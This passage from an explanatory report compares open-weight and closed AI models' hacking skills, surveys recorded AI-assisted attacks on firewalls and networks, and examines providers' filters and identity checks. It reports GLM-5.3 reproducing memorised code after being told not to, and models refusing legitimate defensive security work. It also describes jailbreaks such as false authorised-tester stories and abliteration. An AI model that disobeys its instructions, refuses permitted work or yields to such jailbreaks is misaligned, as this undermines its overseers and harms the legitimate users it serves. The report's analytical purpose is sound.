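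The lag was longer on The Last Ones. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not one of the best models at hacking even then. AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months combines a shorter lag on brief tasks with a longer one on sustained attacks. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

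AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The evidence for a narrowing lag comes from only two open-weight models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them, so it may have slightly underestimated what they can do.

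A lag in months is also hard to interpret when progress comes in jumps. In July, a four-month lag meant that open-weight models had reached the level of leading models in February, before Mythos Preview. AISI added that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would soon match the jump that leading models made in April.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared models in pairs on short tasks that both always solved. The average cost was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 in one pair, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro in the other. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ. At these prices, about 70 full-length runs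 with V4-Pro would cost as much as one with Opus, but the extra runs would help only if V4-Pro sometimes got past the steps where it usually fails.

CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, little more than a third of Mythos Preview's score. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled those two models as an agent at about half the running cost, and cited tests by two security companies. Given the ExploitBench scores, any such parity did not extend to building exploits.

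In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, where it was building exploits. Those tasks do not mention a victim, and legitimate testers routinely do the same work.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the most capable models. According to UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32% on ExploitBench and did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models.

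However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The successful run shows that a model can take over a badly defended network without being able to write a complete exploit for a browser engine. Much of a network attack consists of finding passwords, reusing access and moving from one computer to the next.

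### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. According to Axios, the company had trained the model for cybersecurity work by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported a CyberGym score of 84.5%, higher than those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai also said the model had discovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them, fewer than half, as medium or high severity. The 2,436 are best treated as leads until the projects' maintainers have checked them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) makes a similar point, noting that few of CyberGym's 759 crashes proved to be zero-days.

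Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their own tests in September, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. These exploits worked against V8 and did not have to escape the browser's sandbox.

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. If both models had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large over half the time. The models could still differ, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from Mythos Preview being 3 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and a 6-point lead would make its success rate about one and a half times that of GLM-5.3. The 410 attempts also appear to be ten at each of the 41 flaws, so they are weaker evidence about exploit building in general than 410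 attempts at different flaws would be.

Anthropic's second test covered 100 tasks in open-source programs. In each, a model had to take full control of what the program did next. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, a difference that is again too small to separate them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero. These rates are low, but the rise from zero matters to an attacker who can try many targets.

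Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Vonk points out that Anthropic profits if people conclude that open weights are dangerous, and that its post ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. This is a good reason to look for outside confirmation of its numbers, and the Japanese test provides some. With one attempt at each, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic's rate of 12.2% would give 5, so the two results agree well.

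The Japanese institute almost missed GLM-5.3's ability to build working attacks. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model first scored 0.61 out of 16, well below its predecessor, and submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws. The testers then changed three harness settings that control whether the model's reasoning mode is on and how its earlier reasoning is passed back to it. Its score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2 reached 3.37 under the same settings. Earlier in October, the institute had concluded that advanced exploit-building skill had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. A low score for an open-weight model may just mean that the tester used the wrong settings, and attackers can keep adjusting theirs.

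CAISI's assessment, also from September, called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best US models. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, which sounds more alarming because it compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model four months older, while CAISI used the best US models of the day. GLM-5.3 beat leading US models at reproducing known flaws but was far behind at exploiting them. According to Vonk, the best US model scored 100% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 61.1%. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit building, the scores were 44.4% and 9.4%.

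ExploitBench scores for the same model differ from one tester to another, partly because the scoring differs:

| Model | Tester | Average score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, early July | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI and AISI, late July | 24% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 日本時事新聞 |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and AISI | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
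| Claude Opus 4.8 | CAISI | 38.1% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 32.6% | 日本時事新聞 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | CAISI | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, best of three attempts | 61.1% | Vonk |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, revised settings | 52.1% | 日本時事新聞 |

Differences of a few points between scores from different testers mean little. GLM-5.3's 61.1% is the best of three attempts, which raises the score, so it does not show that the model is better than Mythos Preview. The larger pattern of rapid improvement still holds, as GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score within about two months.

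Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag vary. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking skill to place it where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, a four-month lag reaches April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while a lag of six to seven months reaches January or February, before the jump. The disagreement is therefore about whether open-weight models have caught up with the jump. The evidence that they have is fairly strong for exploiting a browser engine but weaker for hacking skill as a whole.

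### Memorised answers and weak refusals

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

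Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Open-weight models may therefore trail closed ones by up to eight months on whole attacks, which would fit AISI's finding that they are further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

The cheating came up in different tests, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code. The model had apparently seen the original code during training and could spot the flaws by recalling it. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by providing the first clue and sometimes only by supporting a finding the model had already made. No rule forbade this, but it meant that the tests partly measured memory as well as discovery. In further tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited the model from reproducing code from memory, but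 the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way.

Closed models also rely on memorised code, so memorisation alone does not explain how GLM-5.3 compares with them. It does cast some doubt on all scores from well-known open-source programs, including V8. It is unclear how much memorisation would help with router firmware. A model is unlikely to have memorised a manufacturer's private code, but routers also contain many open-source components, often in old versions with publicly known flaws. A model that recognised such a flaw from memory would be just as useful to an attacker as one that worked it out.

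GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. It does refuse when someone openly asks for help attacking a critical system, so Anthropic's researchers tried three ways around those refusals, 50 times each, in a simulated setting. The model complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts. Fasano and colleagues say these methods did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because, by Vonk's account, only the method with the 64% rate was available against Claude. The other two, including abliteration, which always worked, require more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers. The 64% rate does show that GLM-5.3's refusals were weaker under the same kind of pressure. The two higher rates are mostly a result of publishing the weights, and would probably be high for other open-weight models too.

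### What an exploit costs

The Japanese test of GLM-5.3 cost about $679 for all 41 flaws, or about $97 for each of the seven cases of arbitrary code execution. Anthropic's researchers also ran sessions outside the benchmark. In one, GLM-5.3 worked for a day on a popular browser while a researcher spent less than an hour supervising it. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. In another, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours. Vonk says that run cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. These are selected sessions run by experts, so they show what is possible more than what is typical.

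In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) studied a situation closer to that of router owners. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw in the browser, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update, so anyone can study it to learn what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from the victim.

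Firefox users get their updates soon afterwards, whereas an exploit that someone builds from a router patch could stay useful for years.

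## Recorded attacks on network devices with AI help

Since early 2026, Google, Amazon and several security companies have described how attackers used AI models outside researchers' controlled tests. Some attackers targeted routers, firewalls or gateways. These cases range from attackers asking a chatbot questions, with no known result, to the compromise of hundreds of firewalls.

### Attempts, assisted attacks and attacks that AI made possible

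Suppose someone wants to break into the veterinary clinic's router from the earlier example. If they ask a model for help and there is no evidence that a break-in followed, the case is an attempt. If they get in and the model did part of the work, but they could have done that part themselves, it is an assisted attack. AI made the attack possible only if this person would otherwise have failed, perhaps because they cannot program and nobody had published a working exploit.

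To tell whether AI merely assisted an attack or made it possible, investigators need to know what the attacker could have done alone, which chat logs and captured files rarely show. AI can also increase the scale of an attack without having made it possible. If a criminal could have broken into 60 routers alone and breaks into 600 with a model's help, the attack still counts as assisted, even though AI accounts for nine-tenths of the break-ins.

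### What Google reported in May 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on evidence of how people use Google's Gemini models and on break-ins that Google's security staff investigate elsewhere.

A China-linked group that Google calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or similar expert, and used made-up scenarios to get its help in looking for flaws in embedded devices, including firmware from TP-Link, a large maker of home routers. A false story like this is a simple jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse. Google does not name any flaw the group found, any exploit or any victim, or say how useful Gemini's answers were, so the evidence shows only an attempt.

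North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive requests to have a model analyse publicly known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI, but doesn't connect it to any particular device or break-in, so this also counts as an attempt. APT45's work may still matter more to router owners than UNC2814's search for new flaws, because so few owners install updates.

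APT27, another group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up development of software for managing a fleet of devices. Google believes the software supports a relay network that hides where attacks come from. It was set to route traffic through three devices in sequence, whereas an ordinary VPN, a service that hides a user's address, usually uses one. The supported devices include routers and mobile Wi-Fi units, which suggests to Google that the group uses 4G or 5G SIM cards to get internet addresses that look like home connections. Google does not say whether the group hijacked or bought these devices. It also reports no attack that used the software, so this too counts as an attempt, although Gemini did give the group useful help.

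In the report's criminal case, several criminals were planning a mass attack with a zero-day in a popular open-source program for administering computers through a web page, not in a router. If they had a valid username and password, the flaw let them skip two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Google says this is the first time it has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop.

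Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. Its main evidence is the style of the exploit code, which had many tutorial-style comments, very tidy formatting, and a severity score that did not exist anywhere else. Google also points to the type of flaw, an unjustified assumption about trust that the developer had written into the program. Conventional tools tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and dangerous handling of data, while a model can detect that the code contradicts its purpose.

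The code's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the exploit. The type of flaw does not settle this either, since human testers also find logic errors. Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, so it presumably had no chat logs to check. Attackers can also quickly delete telltale comments, so checking the style will miss more careful attackers.

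Google told the software's maker about the flaw and says that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The Next Web reported more firmly that the mass attack was prevented. No known break-in followed, so the case counts as an attempt. It is somewhat relevant to routers because a router settings page that trusts the wrong visitor has the same sort of flaw.

Attackers were already finding zero-days in network devices at a steady rate. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google counted 43 zero-days that attackers exploited in business technology in 2025, and about half of them (21) were in security and networking appliances. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its count may be incomplete. A single suspected AI-assisted zero-day adds little to that total, though some of the 21 may have involved AI without anyone noticing.

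### The FortiGate break-ins

The clearest case involving network devices was published in February 2026, three months before Google's report. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, described how a Russian-speaking attacker or very small group compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. FortiGate firewalls are made by Fortinet, and many organisations also use them to let staff connect from outside.

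The attacker searched for firewall management pages that had been left open to the internet and tried common passwords. This worked where the owners had set a weak or reused password and required no second login check. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Each firewall's settings contained more passwords and a map of the network behind it, which the attacker used to reach the organisation's computers. In several organisations, the attacker stole the full database of account credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before locking a victim's files and demanding payment, but Amazon does not report that this attacker went on to do either.

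The number of victims is probably lower than the 600 firewalls, because Amazon found clusters of devices that each probably belonged to one large organisation or to a company that manages firewalls for others. Amazon does not say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown.

Amazon knows so much about the case because the attacker left plans, victims' data and code unencrypted on a public server. These files are far better evidence of AI use than the style of one exploit. They show that the attacker relied on at least two commercial AI services. The attacker used one to write most of the tools and plan the attacks, and consulted another when stuck inside a particular network. The attacker once gave the second service a victim's complete network layout, along with working passwords.

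AI increased the scale of the attacks and wrote programs that sorted the stolen settings, surveyed the networks behind the firewalls and tracked results. Amazon would normally expect so much custom software to come from a well-funded team. The programs were crude and broke in unusual situations but were good enough for this purpose.

Inside the networks, the attacker tried to exploit several known flaws and mostly failed, because the owners had installed patches, closed the connections the exploits needed or used versions without the flaw. Even with AI help, the attacker could not repair a failed exploit or think of another approach. In their notes, the attacker described one victim's main systems as well protected. When a target proved difficult, they usually moved on to an easier one.

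The FortiGate campaign tried common passwords on exposed firewalls, an old technique that is easy to automate. CRN's headline, *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, suggests that AI made the attack possible, and Amazon argues that a campaign of this size would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team. Both claims seem too strong for the firewall breaches themselves. The SocksEscort service hijacked about 369,000 devices over roughly six years, for most of which AI models were poor at hacking. That is around 170 devices a day, compared with about 15 a day in the FortiGate campaign. The comparison is rough, since a company firewall can lead to a whole office network, but it shows that a large number of hijacked devices is not in itself a sign of AI.

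The FortiGate campaign is best classed as an assisted attack. The argument that AI made it possible is stronger for the stage after the firewalls were breached, because someone who could not repair a broken exploit probably could not have written all those programs alone. Even in that stage, the attacker relied heavily on well-known open-source hacking tools. The models also predated the April 2026 jump in exploit-building skill, so an equally unskilled attacker might now succeed at some steps where this one failed.

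### Botnets and ransomware later in 2026

A botnet is a network of hijacked machines, often including routers, under one operator's control. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* that a hacker had got an agent running on Google's Gemini to help by claiming to be an authorised tester. The hacker created a small botnet with its help, so this was an assisted attack. However, botnets can also consist of servers or office computers, and criminals built far larger ones long before language models.

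Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published in August, analyses a botnet program written for Linux machines with a type of processor found in some routers and many other devices. The hijacked machines, which contain no AI, scan for new victims, spread the program and attack other networks. The operator's copy, which controls the rest, regularly sends a report on the botnet's condition to a language model and turns parts of the reply into a list of proposed actions. Some minor actions run automatically, but the more serious ones wait until the operator approves the whole list.

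The AI model in ToxNetV2 is GLM-5.2. Anyone can download its weights, but the operator used a copy hosted by the chip company NVIDIA, along with a jailbreak to suppress refusals. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still see an attacker's use of it and cut them off. Joe Security's analysis shows what the program can do, but not that the model's advice led to any break-ins, so on this evidence the AI part is only an attempt.

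The later case most similar to the FortiGate campaign involves criminals who work with two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports what the security company SOCRadar found on a server the attackers had left exposed. The server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions with AI agents. A person gave the agent instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, and the agent carried out the break-in. The criminals targeted an estimated 62 organisations, mainly through remote-access systems used by staff or administrators, including VPN gateways.

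The attackers' records list seven known flaws. The attackers had exploited three, all in software for remote support or for managing computers and websites. They had the only listed gateway flaw ready to use, but SOCRadar had not confirmed a break-in that used it. Reused passwords seem to have mattered more. In one case, a single password opened the VPN, the servers, the backups and the security software. The attackers' logs record mixed results against victims' security products.

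This was an assisted attack, and the evidence of AI's involvement is strong because it comes from the attackers' sessions. The attackers used hosted commercial models. When a model refused a request, the operator rewrote it to look like an authorised test instead of switching to another model.

### Faster attacks on other systems

In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were beginning to show interest in building AI agents. By autumn, many were using ready-made ones. ARTEX, an open-source platform that runs several agents together, is the best documented. It was released in July, and its developer says it is for authorised security tests. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that various attackers have used it since at least August, in some cases gaining privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one campaign,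 attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

Routers play little part in these attacks. Most of the entry routes the FBI lists are mistakes in websites and cloud accounts, or weak or stolen passwords. The nearest thing to an attack on a network device is the use of stolen VPN settings, which let an intruder pass through a gateway as if they were an employee.

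*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked spying group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. To reach the internal network of a Greek government body, the agent used VPN settings from an employee's sent mail and a key that the human operator said came from a 2024 leak. The agent relied on old security failures, and the operator had supplied some of what it used.

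The figure of 200 is the number of organisations attacked. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of them and carried out further activity. More may have been compromised, but the figure of 200 is not comparable with Amazon's count of more than 600 devices, which includes only devices that an attacker got into.

Zorz also describes an unrelated campaign, reported by the security company Kaspersky, in which people broke into educational institutions by hand and then installed software that let an AI agent take over. The agent reached the most powerful accounts on the network within three to four days. Both campaigns are assisted attacks because people chose the targets and, in the one Kaspersky reported, also broke in themselves.

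Microsoft reported a break-in at an internet provider in which the intruders were reading customer records within seven minutes and had planted programs on three more servers within 13, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). Microsoft says AI assisted parts of the work but does not call the attack fully autonomous. It found the same habits in seven other intrusions. The machines attacked were Linux servers, but an internet provider may manage its customers' routers remotely, so a break-in there could eventually affect those routers too. Switzerland has also confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

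In November, Google reported that attackers were using an AI system to turn security patches into exploits. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that no person was involved in that step, and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) adds that the system also launched the exploits. Skilled people have long done the same work by hand, so the system's autonomy does not prove that AI made these attacks possible. But automation does reduce the labour per patch, which matters most for devices that owners rarely update, such as routers.

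Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view of the agent attacks it has handled. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the centre as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. The attacks did become faster, more persistent and cheaper. This fits the FortiGate case well. It also means that the measures that protected the victim Amazon called "well-protected" should still work, provided that owners apply them before an agent attacks.

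The number of installations is growing quickly. ARTEX's developer withdrew it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies kept circulating. The FBI cited a count of over 1,600 control consoles visible on the internet in early November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a later count of 8,427, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. These are installations, not attacks, and researchers and legitimate testers may run some of them. Because the count goes by internet address, a console that changes address could be counted twice.

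### What providers and investigators can see

Each AI company can see only how people use its own services. Google can examine a suspicious Gemini account, but not what the same person asks Claude or DeepSeek. Google's May report describes groups that pool accounts from several providers, or automatically open and cancel them, so that each company sees only part of their activity. The FortiGate attacker used at least two services. ARTEX can work with models from many developers, and the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese ones, especially cheap versions of DeepSeek.

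Most of the recorded cases involving network devices concern hosted models. No provider can see when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, so hosted models would make up most of the recorded cases even if many attackers were using private copies.

Investigators can learn more from victims' networks and attackers' servers. However, the FortiGate and ransomware cases are known in such detail because the attackers left their files in the open. More careful attackers, who are probably also more skilled, will appear less often in the record. Hijacked home routers also provide little evidence, since they usually have no security software to detect an intruder. If someone used a model at home to find a zero-day in router firmware and then exploited it quietly, a victim might find the exploit but couldn't tell how the attacker had discovered the flaw.

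Signs of AI use will also become less informative as more attackers use AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that all attackers have probably benefited from AI in some way. If so, investigators learn little more from AI-written code on an attacker's server than from a search history. To show that AI made an attack possible, they need evidence of what the attacker could do without it. Amazon could at least estimate this because the FortiGate attacker kept notes on what went wrong.

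## Dual use and the controls on hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can decide what the model helps with and who may use it. To do this well, the provider has to tell defenders from attackers, but the two often make identical requests.

### Four people with the same request

Knowledge or a tool is dual use if it serves both defence and attack. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes security work in general as dual use, because the skills a team needs to find and fix a vulnerability also help an attacker exploit it. Some tasks mostly help one side, such as sorting through a company's security alerts for defence or writing a ransom note for attack. A working exploit helps both sides about equally. An intruder needs one to get in, but a manufacturer may also need one to learn how serious a flaw is and whether the patch works.

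Suppose four people each give a model the firmware of the veterinary clinic's router and ask it to find a way past the password on the settings page and show that the method works.

An engineer at the router's maker wants to patch the flaw before anyone else finds it. A tester hired by the clinic wants to know whether a stranger could get in, and has permission to test the clinic's router but not the identical one in the dental practice next door. A curious hobbyist has bought the same model second-hand. Testing it at home endangers nobody, but any flaw will also exist in other people's routers, and the hobbyist could report it, publish it or sell it. An intruder wants to send traffic through the clinic's connection.

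All four can send the same firmware file with the same prompt. The file does not show whether the sender has permission, which depends on contracts and ownership, or what they plan to do with the answer. Proof of ownership would not rule out the intruder, who can buy a second-hand router to practise on. Anyone can add a sentence claiming to be an authorised tester, and attackers already do.

The text of a request can reveal who is asking, as when an intruder names a victim or asks for help with extortion. The file can also be a clue, since the maker has the source code and the other three usually have only machine code. But a careful intruder leaves out the victim's name, and routers contain a lot of open-source code, so having source code doesn't prove that someone is the maker.

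### What a provider can do because it runs the model

The simplest control is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Providers also add filters, or classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes both. The company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords, and added automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious activity.

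Providers can monitor an account across several requests. A question about firmware is ambiguous on its own, but less so if the same account later sends a stranger's passwords, as the FortiGate attacker did with one AI service. The provider can then close the account.

A provider can also send a risky request to a weaker model. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, explains how Anthropic did this with Fable 5. When a request touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system could block it, pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, so it is a poor measure of how often security workers were affected.

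Because everyone uses the provider's copy, the provider can also change these controls for everyone at once. Soon after the two models launched in June 2026, a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced that the company was suspending access to both. They were available again by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 had a new filter that blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. This figure covers only one known technique. Attackers will look for others, but the provider can respond to those in the same way.

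OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that separate the effect of trained refusals from that of filters. OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or building a chain of exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with the filters off, so the trained refusals were enough to stop nearly all of these requests. OpenAI had to train a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to get a model that would do the work. That version completed 95.0% of the requests.

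The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures whether a model responds, not whether the response works. The special version scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, on ExploitGym but lower on ExploitBench under the standard step limit. For much of this work, vetted researchers gain at least as much from the lack of refusals as from any extra skill.

### Why a good filter still blocks many defenders

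Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. Its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones.

The filter blocks 950 of the 1,000 malicious requests and misses 50. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 legitimate requests, which is 9,990. About 91% of the 10,940 blocked requests are therefore legitimate. This happens because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more blocks than all the malicious requests do.

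For half of its blocks to be correct, the provider would have to cut the share of legitimate requests it blocks from 1% to about 0.095% while still catching 95% of the malicious ones. Making the filter less strict would be easier, but it would let more attackers through.

Defenders also get most of the wrong blocks, because their requests look more like attacks than other legitimate requests do. If 20,000 of the legitimate requests concern security and all 9,990 wrong blocks fall on those, the filter blocks about half of all legitimate security requests, yet the provider can still truthfully report an error rate of 1%.

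These numbers are invented, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Even vetted researchers complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model made for them. OpenAI's test supports their complaints, since that model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests.

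Models also refused to build exploits for Niels Provos and for Forescout. Provos only wanted to find out how serious a flaw was, as researchers should before reporting one. These cases show that models sometimes refuse legitimate work, but not how often. Most of the other evidence comes from the providers.

The providers' main reply is that defenders should apply for special access. Anthropic says its general models deliberately block most cyber work, though it is trying to reduce mistaken blocks on ordinary secure programming. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists tasks still open to everyone, including reviewing code, patching known issues and looking for vulnerabilities in one's own source code. Analysing malware or testing whether an exploit works may trigger the filters. These limits suit the router maker's engineer, who has the source code, much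 better than the hired tester or the hobbyist.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that, as far as the company knew, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model, and that dual use made it hard to build safeguards that were both strong and precise. Anthropic released Fable 5 the same month. The company seems to have accepted less precise safeguards, which is reasonable for a dangerous capability but means that many of the requests wrongly blocked come from defenders.

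### What identity checks add

A filter that uses only the text of a request cannot tell legitimate users from malicious ones when they send the same text. If the 1,000 malicious requests looked exactly like the 20,000 legitimate security requests in the example, any filter that caught 95% of the malicious ones would also block about 95% of the legitimate ones, or 19,000. Better training would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups.

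An identity check uses information from outside the text of a request, such as a passport, a company's registration or a record of reported vulnerabilities. Suppose 20,000 defenders and 1,000 attackers each send one request, and 80% of the defenders pass the check but only 2% of the attackers do. If the provider lifts the block for everyone who passes, 16,000 defenders and 20 attackers can use the model for this work. The other 980 attackers stay blocked, along with 4,000 defenders who could not or would not prove who they were.

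Identity checks also make bans harder to evade, because an attacker can't replace a passport as easily as an anonymous account. The groups in Google's May report opened new anonymous accounts after they were banned. A provider that knows a customer's name can also hold them to the permission they claimed to have.

However, providers cannot determine a user's intentions from the check. An employee of a respected testing firm may break into a system that no client asked the firm to test, and a thief may take over an approved account. Both leading providers have account security rules to guard against such theft. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required all individual accounts in its programme to use hardware security keys, which are small devices that the user plugs in to log in. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods from 15 December, even in its lowest tier.

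### Who gets access at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Individuals can now get Mythos too, through the company's Cyber Verification Program. In July, Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* still described a programme that covered only the Opus and Sonnet models and let professionals continue legitimate work in a category that the company called dual use. Since October it has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

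| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

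Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, any request with a stated malicious purpose, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. It also keeps members' data to look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. It warns that approved members may still find some permitted work blocked.

Under these rules, the four people making the same request would get different answers. The engineer at the router maker could use the Defense tier to check reported flaws in the company's products, but would need Red Team access to develop an exploit. The hired tester's firm would need Red Team access and separate approval for client work. If the firm is small and lacks the usual industry credentials, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. The hobbyist could join the Defense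 tier with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, but no tier lets an individual develop exploits. The intruder would have to use a false identity or someone else's account, or pass as a hobbyist and accept that Anthropic keeps a record.

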